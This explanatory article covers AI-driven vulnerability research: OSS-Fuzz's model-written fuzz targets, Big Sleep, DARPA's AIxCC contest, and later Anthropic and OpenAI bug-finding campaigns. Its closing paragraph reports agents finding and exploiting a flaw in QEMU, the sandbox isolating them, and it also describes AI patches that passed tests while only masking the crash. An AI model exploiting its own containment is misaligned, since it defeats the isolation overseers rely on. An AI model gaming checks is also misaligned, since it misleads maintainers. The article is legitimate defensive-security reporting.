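# DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, OSS-Fuzz, Big Sleep and the rise of AI vulnerability research

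## How do OSS-Fuzz and Big Sleep use language models to find software flaws?

Google uses large language models to find software flaws in two projects. In OSS-Fuzz, a free testing service for open-source software, the models write tests, while in Big Sleep, an AI agent, they examine source code directly. Google worked on these projects over the same years as the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025 and held the final round in August 2025 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas.

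Suppose an open-source library opens image files, each of which begins with a number giving the picture's width. The library reserves memory for 1,000 pixels per row, then copies in as many pixels as the stated width. If that width is 5,000, the copy runs past the end of the reserved memory and overwrites whatever is next to it. A flaw like this is a vulnerability if an attacker could use it to do harm, here by sending someone a doctored picture. The library's maintainers are the people who look after it and decide which changes go in. As long as they do not know of the flaw, it is a zero-day in the sense used by Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic. Attackers may already have found it. Once someone reports the flaw, it usually receives a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

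Fuzzing looks for such flaws by brute force. A fuzzer generates huge numbers of image files, most of them malformed, feeds them to the library and records which ones make it fail. Because a library does not run by itself, somebody has to write a fuzz target (also called a harness), a small piece of code that passes the fuzzer's input to a particular function. Overwriting a few neighbouring bytes often causes no visible trouble, so developers build the library with a sanitizer, code that checks memory accesses and stops the program at the first bad one. The file that caused the crash is then evidence that the flaw is real.

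### Fuzz targets written by a model

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016. The service continuously runs fuzzers on open-source projects that have signed up and reports any failures to the maintainers. According to Google, it had found more than 11,000 vulnerabilities by November 2024.

OSS-Fuzz can test only the code that its fuzz targets reach. For example, a target that only opens images will never test the code that saves them, however long it runs. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to write any additional targets, and in August 2023 Google (2023) proposed using a language model for part of this work.

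A tool called Fuzz Introspector first picks out code that existing fuzz targets barely exercise and that looks worth testing. The framework puts this code into a prompt, along with information about the project, and the model drafts a fuzz target. If the draft does not compile, the framework returns the error messages to the model, which tries again until the target builds. A short run then exposes obvious mistakes in the target, which the model also corrects. Finally, the target runs for longer, and the model sorts the crashes by working out the root cause of each. This sorting matters because a badly written target can crash sound code, for instance by calling a function with arguments that no real program would pass.

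At first the model only drafted fuzz targets and fixed their compile errors. By January 2024, when Google released the framework as open source, the model was reliably producing targets that reached new code in 160 projects, but for many others it had never produced a working target. Part of the problem was missing information, since a model that has not seen a project's type definitions may invent them. Google's engineers indexed the projects on OSS-Fuzz and added function and type definitions, cross-references and existing unit tests to the prompts. By November 2024 the model could handle every step from drafting a target to sorting the resulting crashes, and only writing the fix remained to be automated.

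The results Google published that month cover 272 C and C++ projects. The new targets added more than 370,000 lines of code coverage across these projects. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. The fuzzers used these targets to find 26 vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours.

The most prominent of the 26 was CVE-2024-9143, in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet depends on. Google reported it on 16 September 2024, and a fix came out on 16 October. The flaw had probably been in the code for two decades, and Google judged that no existing human-written target could have exposed it. A person could presumably have written a target that did, but nobody had. The model did work that there were too few people to do, and it did not need to be very strong to do it. According to SC Media, all 26 finds came from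 targets written with code-bison, an older Google model than the Gemini 1.5 Pro that Big Sleep was already using that autumn.

An AI-written target found a new vulnerability in cJSON, a small library for handling the JSON data format, in a function that already had a human-written target. Fuzzing teams commonly measure their progress by line coverage, meaning which lines of code have run at least once during testing, but a line can run without revealing its flaw. In the imaginary image library, a picture 200 pixels wide runs the faulty copying line without any trouble, so the line counts as covered even though it fails when the picture is 5,000 pixels wide. Whether a line fails can depend just as much on the program's settings or the route it took to that line, which is why Google argues for writing new kinds of targets even for code that already has one.

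### From Naptime to Big Sleep

Since mid-2023, Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, had been trying to give a language model the working conditions of a human researcher. The team named the project Naptime because it might let them nap while it did their job. Glazunov and Brand (2024) presented it partly as a response to CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests from Meta on which language models had done badly. In Meta's test, the model received a whole source file and had to produce an input that would crash the program, in one attempt and without written reasoning. Human researchers instead form a guess, try it, look at what happened and try again.

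Naptime lets a model do the same, with four tools:

- a code browser, which shows the source of any function or variable and the places that refer to it;
- a Python interpreter, for exact arithmetic and for building complicated inputs;
- a debugger, which runs the program under test and lets the model pause it and inspect values along the way;
- a reporter, through which the model declares success or gives up.

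The team compiles the program with AddressSanitizer, which makes memory errors show up as crashes. An attempt that the model marks as successful counts only after a separate controller confirms that the program crashed. Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would weigh several guesses within one attempt, but they found this very inefficient. Naptime therefore makes several independent attempts, of up to 16 steps each in these tests, and uses the automatic check to identify the successful ones.

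The headline gain was as much as twentyfold, from 0.05 to 1.00 on Meta's buffer-overflow tests, which involve the same kind of error as the image library. But this compares Meta's single attempts with Naptime's best of many. For a fairer comparison, Glazunov and Brand also ran the plain prompt repeatedly. Given 20 attempts, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20 with the plain prompt and 1.00 with Naptime. The gain was smaller on a harder group of memory-corruption tests, where the scores were 0.42 and 0.76, or 0.32 and 0.55 after Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended shortcut from the test programs. They also acknowledged that the exercise was artificial, since every test program contains a bug and the input always arrives by the same route, whereas much of real security research lies in finding the right place to look.

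After Naptime grew into Big Sleep, a joint effort with Google DeepMind, the agent narrowed its search through variant analysis, which starts from a flaw that has already been fixed and looks for similar flaws that the fix left in place. Attackers do this by hand, and Google Project Zero kept seeing them exploit variants of patched flaws that fuzzing had not caught. The team also thought variant analysis suited language models better than an open-ended search, because it starts from a concrete theory that where there was one bug, there is probably a similar one nearby.

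For the first large trial, the team chose SQLite, a widely used database engine, after Team Atlanta, a competitor in AIxCC, found a less serious flaw in it. The engineers collected recent changes to SQLite's code, threw out the trivial ones and gave the agent the text and description of each remaining change. They asked it to search the current code for related problems that might remain.

In the successful run, the agent first targeted functions that turned out not to contain the flaw. It adapted a test that had come with the change, but the test needed a component missing from the team's build and failed. The agent then searched the source for a built-in substitute and wrote a new query around it. The query crashed the program, though not quite for the reason the agent had been pursuing, and the agent explained the cause clearly only after the crash. SQLite numbers a table's columns from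 zero and uses −1 as a special marker for the row's own identifier. One function treated this marker as an ordinary column number, so it could write to memory just before the start of an array. In the build the agent was testing, an internal check caught the bad value and stopped the program. Release builds leave out such checks, and the team thought the error was probably exploitable in them.

SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, in early October 2024, before the faulty code appeared in an official release. Project Zero believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. That claim depends largely on the word "exploitable", because Team Atlanta had already found a flaw in SQLite.

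Fuzzing had missed the flaw largely because of how it was configured. The target that OSS-Fuzz used left out the affected component, and another target contained an older version of the function that predated the mistake. The team then used AFL, a general-purpose fuzzer, on a build that included the flawed code, but it had not found the flaw after 150 CPU-hours. Adding the relevant keywords to AFL's dictionary did not solve the problem either. AFL seemed likely to find the flaw quickly only if one of its starting examples already closely resembled the crashing input.

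This is suggestive, but the test was small. A hundred and fifty CPU-hours is about six days on a single processor core, far less fuzzing than OSS-Fuzz gives its projects. The team also conceded that AFL is poorly suited to SQL, a text language, because the program immediately rejects most random inputs as invalid. In 2024, the team thought that a fuzzer built for the particular target would probably find vulnerabilities at least as well as Big Sleep.

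### The SQLite flaw that attackers already knew

Google made a bolder claim in its next SQLite announcement. In *A summer of security*, Walker (2025), Google's president of global affairs, described CVE-2025-6965, a flaw that only attackers had known of and were about to use. Walker wrote that the company believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability in the wild.

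The flaw affects queries that compute aggregates, such as totals or averages, over more than 32,767 columns. SQLite truncates the number it uses to track the columns and may then read past the end of an array, according to the technical descriptions that Openwall (2025) gathered.

According to a Google spokesperson in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, the company's threat intelligence group found signs that someone was preparing to use a zero-day but could not identify the vulnerability. The group passed its limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw.

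So threat intelligence provided the warning that an unknown flaw existed and that someone meant to use it. Walker's statement that Google could "predict" the attack also rests on that work. The agent helped to find the flaw's place in the code, which is useful when time is short. Joyce (2025), writing in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* as head of Google's threat intelligence, said that a person would otherwise have had to pore over two versions of the source code by hand. That suggests the clues had already narrowed the search considerably, but outsiders can't judge how far because Google declined to describe the clues. The CVE entry, which appears in CIRCL's *CVE-2025-6965 (GCVE-0-2025-6965)* (2025), credits the find to Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep", which fits the spokesperson's account better than the announcement.

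Google's claim that the attack was "foiled" is also hard to check. SQLite's developers released the repaired version on 28 June 2025, more than two weeks before Google's announcement, but a repair protects only those who install it, and Google would not say who the attackers were. Specialists also disagree about whether the flaw was critical, as Google called it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a score of 9.8 out of 10 on one version of the standard severity scale and 7.2 on a newer one. The software company Red Hat rates the flaw "Important" in its own *CVE-2025-6965*, because an attacker needs to be able to run their own complex queries on the database.

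### What the two projects find now

Big Sleep's finds have been easier to follow since that July, when Google began a trial of a new disclosure policy. Google now announces within about a week that it has reported a vulnerability and names the affected product, and the vendor has 90 days to fix the flaw before the details come out (Willis, 2025). The first published batch, in August 2025, held 20 vulnerabilities. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* lists the affected software, which includes a graphics engine, a multimedia framework, printer filters and an embeddable JavaScript engine. A Google spokesperson said in Ammon News' *Google says its AI-based bug hunter found 20 security vulnerabilities* that the agent found and reproduced each flaw without help, and that a human expert checked every report before it went out.

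Google does not appear to have published an overall total since then. The best recent numbers cover only V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Since April 2026, Big Sleep has examined new changes to V8 once a day and written a test case for each bug it finds. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared six months of Big Sleep's reports with those of Fuzzilli, a fuzzer that Google runs on the same code.

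| V8, April to September 2026 | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without duplicates | 45 | 37 |

The lead changes twice, depending on what one counts. Big Sleep's 441 reports include many configuration and integration problems that are real but matter little for security. Fuzzilli's 178 include duplicates, because the reporting system can mistake one flaw for two if it causes crashes that look slightly different. The last row counts only vulnerabilities for which a developer committed at least one fix, excluding duplicates and reports of intended behaviour. Groß calls the result roughly a tie. That is notable because Fuzzilli is a specialised fuzzer for JavaScript engines. In 2024, the Big Sleep team expected that sort of tool to do at least as well as its agent.

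Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that Big Sleep and CodeMender, a repair agent from Google DeepMind, together kept more than 20 vulnerabilities out of the released version of Chrome in May 2026. This figure covers the whole browser and may overlap with the V8 count, so the two cannot be added together. Chrome's security team has also built an agent, separate from Big Sleep, that searches the wider codebase.

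*From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) announced in July that OSS-Fuzz can now attach a patch from CodeMender to reports of memory-safety flaws in C and C++ projects, a step that was missing in 2024. Google engineers review each patch while the feature is in beta.

### Better fuzzing and closer reading

In OSS-Fuzz, the model prepares the fuzz target and a conventional fuzzer runs the search. Once the target works, the fuzzer can try millions of inputs without using the model or any information about the code's purpose. OSS-Fuzz uses the model again only to sort crashes. In Big Sleep, the model does the searching, much as a human researcher would. It reads a code change, forms a theory of what might have gone wrong and builds an input to test it. It can therefore find flaws that coverage feedback would not lead a fuzzer towards, such as the first one it found in SQLite.

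Fuzzing still has advantages over language models. Kilian and Ingram say its rate of false alarms is near zero, and they consider continuous scanning with the strongest models too expensive for most open-source projects. Groß notes that Google has put some effort into making its fuzzing efficient but has not yet done the same for Big Sleep, so there is no good figure for the difference in cost per flaw. Google's Chrome team still finds fuzzing especially good at exposing flaws that arise between distant parts of a program or from a combination of seemingly unrelated operations.

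The two methods often find different flaws in V8, so the choice between them is not only a matter of price. Only 25% of the specific bugs in the six-month comparison overlapped. This count tends to miss matches, so Groß also ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 to see how many both methods could in principle have found. The estimate was roughly 60%, which would still leave about two in five that only one of the methods could find.

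## What did AIxCC take from Google's work, and what did it measure?

DARPA built the AIxCC final on OSS-Fuzz, and the Google engineers behind that service helped design the challenges. DARPA calls the competing systems cyber reasoning systems (CRSs). Because the organisers had planted most of the flaws, they could count the flaws that the CRSs missed as well as those they found.

### Google's part in the contest

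Before the August 2024 semifinal, Google built a trial CRS that used almost no AI, to see how far existing tools would get with DARPA's sample challenge, a flaw in the Linux kernel. Google's engineers adapted the fuzzer AFL to the kernel, but hours of fuzzing did not easily expose the flaw unless they supplied starting inputs close to one that triggered it. For repairs, they proposed finding the code change that had introduced the flaw and undoing parts of it until the crash stopped and the tests still passed. They called this "rather brute force" and expected it to fail on subtler repairs.

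Google's engineers suggested that contestants ask a language model for starting inputs, or for a script that generates them, and pointed to earlier experiments with the idea at New York University. Six of the seven finalists later used this approach, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the finalists' code and the contest's records. Google also promised to build the contest's advances into OSS-Fuzz, though the patching that OSS-Fuzz gained in July 2026 came from Google's own CodeMender.

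For the semifinal, the organisers prepared each software project separately, which took a lot of engineering. For the final, they switched to OSS-Fuzz projects and AIxCC's own copy of the OSS-Fuzz tools, which stayed compatible with the public version. Each scored challenge therefore came with fuzz targets already written. Google had used its language models to write fuzz targets, but the contest hardly tested this ability because the organisers did not score the five challenges that came without them.

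Google's fuzzing tools mattered far more to the contest than its models did. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in model credits, or $50,000 per finalist. In the final, about 94% of the teams' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the other 6% went to Google and xAI.

There is no sign that Big Sleep took part in AIxCC. It was not a finalist, and Zhang and colleagues do not list it among the tools inside the finalists' systems. The two are easy to confuse because Walker called AIxCC "our" challenge with DARPA in the same announcement that praised Big Sleep. The documented influence ran from the contest to Google, when Team Atlanta's discovery of a bug in SQLite at the semifinal prompted Google Project Zero to try Big Sleep on the same program.

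### The rules of the final

DARPA announced the winners at DEF CON on 8 August 2025, but the systems had competed earlier that summer. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) scheduled the scored round to open on 26 June and barred teams from accessing their own systems once it began. Seven CRSs ran for about 143 hours, and each could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

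The 48 scored challenges came from 24 open-source projects written in C or Java and contained 63 known vulnerabilities. DARPA calls all 63 synthetic, meaning planted, although the organisers came across a few real ones while preparing the challenges. In 16 challenges, a flaw could be anywhere in the project. In the other 32, the CRS also received a change to the code, and only flaws that the change introduced or exposed counted.

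A CRS earned up to 2 points for a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that reliably crashed the program through one of the supplied fuzz targets. It earned up to 6 for a patch. The patched program had to build, pass its functional tests and withstand every PoV for that flaw, including those from rival teams. In the imaginary image library, a patch that rejected only pictures 5,000 pixels wide would stop one team's PoV but not a rival's that used a different width.

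The organisers also sent out 13 bug reports of the kind that automatic code checkers produce, five of which were false. A system earned up to 1 point for a correct verdict on whether a report was true. It could gain up to 7 more points by linking a PoV, a patch and a report for the same flaw, but it lost points for a wrong link. The points for PoVs, patches and verdicts fell over time, to half at the deadline.

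Finally, the organisers multiplied the score for each challenge by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of a system's submissions that were accurate. The penalty is negligible at 90% accuracy and about 6% at 50%. This probably understates how much a maintainer would object to receiving one bad patch for every good one.

### How the systems combined fuzzing with language models

All seven systems ran many fuzzers in parallel. BugBuster, the CRS of the university team 42-b3yond-6ug, added a language model in the simplest way. A team member explains in *Two-year Recap* (2025) that the model read the fuzz targets and the project's code, then wrote Python scripts that generated starting inputs for the fuzzers. Another component reran each crash to confirm it and grouped crashes that seemed to have the same cause. The model then drafted a patch for each group. To avoid submitting duplicates,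 the system tested each patch against the crashes from other groups. If two patches each stopped the other group's crashes, it kept only one.

Five teams also had a model build the crashing input itself. In most of these systems, language models and conventional code-analysis tools first listed suspicious places in the code, and an agent then tried to trigger a flaw at each one. Three teams split that last step between two agents. In the image library, one agent would build a valid picture that reached the faulty copying line, and a second would increase the width until the copy overran.

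All five passed the model's inputs, including failed attempts, to the fuzzers. An attempt that nearly works can give a fuzzer the kind of starting example that AFL lacked for the SQLite flaw.

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the competition. It ran three bug-finding systems with different designs so that a failure in one would not stop the others. Its members found that GPT-4o-mini, a small model, often did better on their tasks than larger models.

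### 54 out of 63

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 synthetic vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The award slides by Andrew Carney, the contest's programme manager, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, had put the total at 70, which made the shares 77% and 61%. DARPA corrected the total after a further review, but the old numbers still circulate, and a DARPA podcast uses 70. The corrected announcement also describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities "identified", but it is a share of all 63. The systems patched 80% of the 54 they found.

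No single system found close to 54 vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, reports that its CRS found 28 and patched 19.

At the semifinal, the systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Better AI does not account for all of the improvement between the semifinal and the final. According to *Two-year Recap*, the semifinal budgets were hundreds of times lower. The semifinal challenges also included the Linux kernel, which the organisers dropped for the final.

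The 86% also depends on how hard the flaws were. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), the lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, described the six flaws planted in it as "rather straight forward". Three were near-identical errors in the code for invented protocols. The developer had not studied the other projects closely and said their flaws might have been harder.

The same post asks why the organisers had not put old curl vulnerabilities back into the code. During the scored round, Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway* (2025) had said that many of the flaws would be reinserted old vulnerabilities. But the organisers wrote most of the flaws afresh, using past ones as inspiration. Zhang and colleagues explain that the organisers did this because a language model may have read about an old vulnerability in training.

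### Why Team Atlanta won by so much

Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up. The table combines the scores and spending that Zhang and colleagues took from the contest's records.

| Team | Final score | Points for PoVs | Points for patches | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 | $31,800 |
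| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | $7,800 |

Which systems kept running explained most of the gap. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, then almost stopped scoring around the middle of the round. The most likely cause was a challenge based on Wireshark, a network analyser, whose compiled fuzz targets took up about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's main scheduling machine ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug earned more points for PoVs than anyone except the winner, but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code.

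Team Atlanta's system did nothing on the challenges from one Java project. The team caught a worse fault hours before the deadline. The system skipped files with "fuzz" in their path to avoid patching fuzz targets by mistake, but the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the names of the practice projects.

Accuracy decided second place. Theori was ahead of Trail of Bits until the penalty for wrong submissions took 16 points from it.

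These explanations are partly guesswork, because the teams recorded only some of what their systems were doing. A low score could have resulted from weak technique or a full disk, and it is impossible to tell which from the scoreboard. Zhang and colleagues estimate that reliably running ordinary fuzzing and a basic patching agent would have been enough to finish in the top three.

### Eighteen, 25 or 27 real flaws

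The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted, and there are three different counts of them. DARPA announced 18 on the day of the awards, 12 in Java projects and 6 in C, with 11 patches. Maintainers had meanwhile found and fixed one of the six C flaws themselves. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 distinct zero-days, 12 of them patched, in 10 projects. Woeste gives 27 in *Hack to the Future*. That figure comes from the disclosure work that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) arranged, in which the security firm Ada Logics reproduced each candidate before anyone reported it to a maintainer.

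Much of the difference between the three counts probably comes from timing and definitions, though nobody has published a list that matches them item by item. The count of 18 was made while disclosure was still under way. The 27 are issues that Ada Logics could reproduce, and not all of them were vulnerabilities. For instance, Apache POI warns users to expect any kind of exception when it processes a document, so a finding that only causes an exception does not count as a security flaw there. OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the 27, but it was still unfixed.

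Maintainers had fixed some of the others before the reports arrived. Woeste thinks this is because the projects had already received the contest's fuzz targets, and ordinary fuzzing with those targets found the same bugs. If so, a good fuzz target was enough to find these flaws, much as in Google's experience with OSS-Fuzz.

### What $152 paid for

DARPA compared the average cost of about $152 "per competition task" with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reported flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carney's slides define the figure differently, as the cost per successful PoV, patch, verdict on a bug report, or bundle of linked findings. One vulnerability could therefore count as several successes, while a bounty normally pays for one flaw.

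Even on that definition, the $152 figure is puzzling. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. At $152 each, that total would pay for roughly 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues count fewer than 600 submissions, correct and incorrect, after removing duplicates. DARPA may have included duplicates, since Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw, but DARPA has not published its calculation.

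Trail of Bits spent $39,600 running its system, or about $1,400 for each vulnerability found and $2,100 for each one patched. That is still cheap, but it excludes the $2 million each finalist had received to develop its system over the preceding year.

### What the language models added

Zhang and colleagues tested how many of the 63 vulnerabilities fuzzing could find without a language model. They ran ordinary fuzzers on the fuzz targets that led to the flaws, with 16 processor cores for up to six hours per target, and combined the results of three runs. The fuzzers found 34 vulnerabilities, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Java programs in the contest often expected highly structured inputs, which random changes tend to break, and OSS-Fuzz's starting examples for Java are poorer.

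The CRSs found 22 vulnerabilities that the fuzzers had missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Some could be reached only through compressed or specially encoded data, and others required a valid PDF or spreadsheet with particular contents. A model can work out such formats from the source code. Both approaches missed seven flaws, including two in curl that required several encryption or encoding steps in the right order.

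Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges that supplied a code change. This fits Google's experience with Big Sleep, which also started its searches from recent changes. But the contest gave a stronger hint, because a change that contained a planted flaw was at most about 1,400 lines long, and the rules guaranteed that anything worth points had some connection to it. Big Sleep had no such guarantee when it examined SQLite, and the flaw it found was only loosely related to the change it started from.

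The comparison with plain fuzzing is imprecise. It favored the fuzzers because the researchers pointed them at the right targets, whereas the CRSs had to divide their resources among dozens of challenges. But the fuzzers might have caught more than 34 with a longer run or better starting examples. Zhang and colleagues also did not rerun the CRSs with their language models switched off, which would have tested the models' contribution directly. Instead, they reasonably inferred that the models were responsible for most of the 22, because three teams had added little else to basic fuzzing and all three found flaws that the fuzzers missed.

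The study also has authors with a stake in its findings, including members of Team Atlanta, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse, and staff of Kudu Dynamics, which ran the contest for DARPA. Team Atlanta helped fund the work, and the fuzzing setup and one of the patching agents came from its software. However, the finding that ordinary fuzzing could solve more than half of the challenges does little to improve the reputation of the people who built or solved them.

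### Patches that passed the tests and were still wrong

Zhang and colleagues tried two simpler agents for patching: Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a small agent from Team Atlanta's system. Both received a working PoV and the crash report for each flaw. Two experts then read the patches that built, stopped the crash and passed the functional tests, and judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 wrong (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%).

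Some of these patches hid the symptom, for example by capping how many times a faulty loop could run. Others damaged the program in ways the tests did not cover. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but gave pictures the wrong colours along their edges. The experiment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, so the rates apply to AI from the time of the contest.

The more careful contestants did better. About 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong. Shellphish tested each of its 11 patches with five more minutes of fuzzing before submitting it, and none were wrong. More than two-thirds of the patches from Theori and Fuzzing Brain were wrong, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges. These rates are not strictly comparable with those of the two simpler agents, because each team chose which patches to submit and attempted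 a different set of flaws.

### What Google's announcements left out

Google reported 26 vulnerabilities from AI-written fuzz targets and 20 from Big Sleep, but nobody could say how many others its tools had missed. AIxCC planted a known number of flaws, so its results include the nine that no team found. It also had a fixed budget and published what each team spent, while Google gave no cost for either set of vulnerabilities.

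Google checked Big Sleep's findings itself, whereas AIxCC's organisers reran every proof of vulnerability (PoV) and gave no points for claims without a reproducible crash. They also scored patches, testing each one against inputs from rival teams that had an incentive to make it fail.

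## What have AI companies and AIxCC teams found since the competition?

AI companies have since reported far more flaws than the 54 the AIxCC finalists found. Anthropic announced thousands in April 2026, though people had checked only a small share of them, and OpenAI announced 948 in the Linux kernel that November. Members of the winning AIxCC team joined Microsoft, and the runner-up began working with OpenAI. Several teams kept using their contest systems on open-source software.

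### A find without tools

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model found a flaw in the Linux kernel. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how the security researcher Heelan gave the model some source code and a prompt, but no tools and no way to run the program.

The code came from ksmbd, a file-sharing server inside the kernel. Heelan had already found a use-after-free flaw there by hand, in which a program keeps using memory it has released. Heelan gave o3 the roughly 3,300 lines needed to understand this flaw, and the model found it in 8 of 100 runs. With about 12,000 lines, o3 found it in only 1 of 100 runs, but another run turned up a similar flaw that was new to Heelan. In the new flaw, if two connections shared a session, one could log out and release the user's record while the other was still using it.

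o3 could not test its theories, so Heelan had to read its reports, which included about 50 false ones for each real one. Some of the reports on the first flaw also showed that Heelan's fix for it was incomplete. Heelan was not sure of noticing this in practice among so many false reports.

Giving the model tools made such finds more common. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic told a security conference in 2026 that Claude Code had helped find several remotely exploitable flaws in Linux. One had been there for 23 years, according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*.

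### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026. At first it gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, through its Project Glasswing programme, so they could fix important software before similar models became widely available.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple search method. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, start Claude Code and give it a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code for possible vulnerabilities and runs the program to test them. Many copies work in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files the model rated most likely to contain flaws. A final copy reviews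 each report and filters out trivial problems.

One find was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that people have fuzzed heavily for years. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to, with 65,535 meaning no slice. Real videos have a handful of slices per frame, but a file with 65,536 of them would give one slice the reserved number, and FFmpeg would then write outside the picture's memory. Big Sleep's first SQLite find also came from a mishandled special value. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to use in an attack.

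Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several other important flaws. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. They found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other problems. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

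AddressSanitizer, the tool that Naptime used, confirms the memory errors. It had already proved reliable with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, when all 112 bugs that Anthropic reported to Firefox were real. It cannot confirm logic bugs, in which a program breaks its own rules without crashing, for example by letting the wrong user in.

People did little during the search but a good deal afterwards. Anthropic hired security contractors to check reports before sending them to maintainers. The contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from this that the remaining reports included more than a thousand critical vulnerabilities and thousands of high-severity ones. However, Anthropic sends contractors the flaws that look most severe first, so the 198 were probably not typical of the rest.

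Anthropic presents the finds as zero-days, and one maintainer's experience suggests that other AI tools had also missed most of them. In *Myths in R2Land*, the programmer pancake (2026) describes receiving 372 reports in October on radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs. The reports came from a scanning service that Anthropic had just opened to open-source projects. Pancake had already fixed everything that OpenAI's security programme, Daybreak, had found in radare2 earlier in the year. Pancake tested all 372 reports and saw no false positives.

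### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* announced 948 Linux flaws that let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine (root access). OpenAI counted only flaws for which its agents had built a working exploit, meaning an attack that gains the attacker something.

In the October 2026 search, "scout" agents first chose 2.8 million lines to examine, about 7% of the kernel, according to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026). "Analyst" agents looked for flaws there, and others tried to reproduce each flaw in a virtual machine, a simulated computer. Further agents then wrote exploits and patches.

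The most detailed figures are in Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026). OpenAI's agents proposed 2,308 possible flaws and reproduced 1,724. They wrote 1,169 working exploits, which covered 948 distinct flaws after OpenAI grouped the variants. The model use cost $1.21 million, or $1,279 per distinct flaw. That total covers every stage from discovery to patch, but not the salaries of the people who built the system and reviewed its output.

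Accounts differ on which model OpenAI used. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) and Radar Digital describe an unreleased cybersecurity model, whereas OpenNET names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenNET also reports that a person checked every exploit and patch. Radar Digital says human review comes before OpenAI sends a report to the maintainers. OpenAI had sent hundreds of reports by early November.

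Other people also knew about many of the flaws that OpenAI found. By the end of the ten days of searching and analysis, the kernel already contained fixes for 61, developers were preparing patches for 43 more, and 299 were under public discussion, which together is about two in five of the flaws. Some of this was the Linux developers' own work, but the totals do not separate flaws they had found first from flaws OpenAI had reported to them. Overlap is likely because so many people are now searching the same code with AI. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of CVEs fixed per Linux release has risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000, including some found by other models such as the Chinese GLM-5.3.

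The tests used a standard Linux distribution with its usual protections switched on. Far fewer exploits worked in the hardened setup that Google uses for kernelCTF, a contest that pays people to break into Linux. OpenNET reports that 21 of the 948 exploits gained root access in that setup, nearly as many as the 26 that contestants had demonstrated in all of 2026.

The pipeline also produced an exploit for part of its own test environment. While working on a kernel flaw, an agent kept crashing QEMU, the software that isolated the virtual machine, and traced the crashes to a flaw in QEMU itself. The agent included the flaw in its report, and another agent wrote an exploit for it in the next stage.

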